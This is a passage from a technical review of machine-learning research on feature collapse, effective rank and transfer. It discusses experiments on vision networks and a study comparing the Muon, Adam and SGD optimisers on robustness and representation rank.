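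The projector is also deeper than the encoder, so this comparison has the same weakness as the tunnel experiments. Comparisons between networks are less consistent. In ViT-Tiny, the encoder has more than twice the spread of the ordinary network, but the two have the same transfer error. In VGG17 and ResNet-18, the ordinary network is more collapsed than the encoder but worse at detection.

The cleanest test compared two VGG17s that were identical except that only one was trained with the penalty on its encoder. That network had less collapse and did better at both transfer and detection. This is evidence that collapse helps cause poor transfer, although the penalty may also improve features in other ways.

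Much of the transfer gain depends on replacing batch normalisation with a method that normalises each image separately, as Harun and colleagues did. In VGG17, this change alone cut transfer error from 52.0% to 41.9%. With batch normalisation, their encoder had more spread than the ordinary network (1.40 against 0.77) but slightly worse transfer, so weaker collapse was not enough to improve transfer.

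Stronger collapse did not by itself improve detection either. A projector with one layer instead of two had slightly stronger collapse (0.375 against 0.393), but detection error rose from 65% to 87%. A wider projector had the strongest collapse of the three, at 0.320, and an error of 70%. Collapse can make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect by tightening the familiar classes, but whether it does depends on how the network produces the collapse.

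### The same classes in a new setting

There is little evidence that concentration does harm when the classes stay the same and only their appearance changes. Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted versions of the same images, using the original heads. Source test accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on these images, though not always a reliable one. They had found that higher effective dimension was linked to better performance on new classes, but they did not find this link on the corrupted images.

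In a related result, Masarczyk and colleagues found that probe accuracy fell less in the tunnel for STL-10 than for any other dataset they tried. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10 but takes its images from ImageNet. We would expect the smaller drop if the tunnel mainly removes distinctions that the source classes don't require, although the probes here were new heads.

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, report results that seem to favour higher rank. They compared SGD, which follows the gradient directly, Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient, and Muon, which treats the gradient of each weight matrix as a whole. If the gradient's singular value decomposition is UΣVᵀ, Muon moves the weights along UVᵀ, which gives every direction in the gradient equal size.

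They trained a small vision transformer, ViT-S, on ImageNet with each optimiser. The table shows effective rank averaged over the model's 12 layers, accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images, and accuracy on three other datasets with a new classification head.

| Optimiser | Effective rank | Corrupted images | Flowers | Food | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.86 | 54.1 | 84.6 | 71.6 | 44.8 |
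| SGD | 3.39 | 49.2 | 84.7 | 69.2 | 40.4 |
| Muon | 6.88 | 55.8 | 86.0 | 71.9 | 46.4 |

Muon has the highest rank and the best accuracy in every column. But SGD has nearly twice Adam's rank and is five points less accurate on corrupted images, less accurate on food and cars, and about equal on flowers. If rank were the main cause of the accuracy differences, SGD should have beaten Adam.

The language model results support the same conclusion. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, effective rank was 44% higher with Muon than with Adam, and perplexity on text with typing errors was 4.6% lower. In a model with 354 million parameters, the rank was only 5% higher, but perplexity was 5.1% lower. Muon's robustness advantage stayed about the same when the difference in rank almost disappeared, although the larger models were each trained only once.

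Models trained with Muon may be more robust partly because they are more accurate on clean images. Ruan and colleagues matched the architecture and training budget but not clean accuracy, which was the best predictor of accuracy on corrupted images in Chou and colleagues' experiments.

The ranks are also hard to interpret. For ViT-S, Ruan and colleagues computed them from the average features of each class, which leaves out all variation within classes. They don't describe a centring step, so the length of the overall mean may affect the result. For example, if the mean holds 90% of the total squared length and 50 other directions share the rest equally, the effective rank is about 2. If the mean's share falls to 70%, the effective rank rises to about 6, even though the features still vary equally along the same 50 directions.

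Ruan and colleagues also prove that Muon produces higher effective rank in a simplified one-layer model. It has m groups of n classes, such as several breeds of dog within one group. Each input has a part of size a that identifies its group and a part of size b that identifies its class. Let ρ be the strength with which the trained model represents differences between groups, relative to differences within them. Then

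ρ_Muon = √(1 + a²n/b²)

ρ_Adam = 1 + an/b

With ten groups of ten classes and a = b, ρ is 3.3 for Muon and 11 for Adam. Adam therefore concentrates much more of the representation on the nine directions that separate groups. The effective rank is about 54 for Muon and 14 for Adam, out of a possible 99.

At the same training loss, a smaller ρ also gives a larger average margin, which is the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. Ruan and colleagues use this to explain Muon's robustness. In their model, the optimiser determines ρ, and ρ determines both rank and margin, so higher rank does not cause the larger margin.
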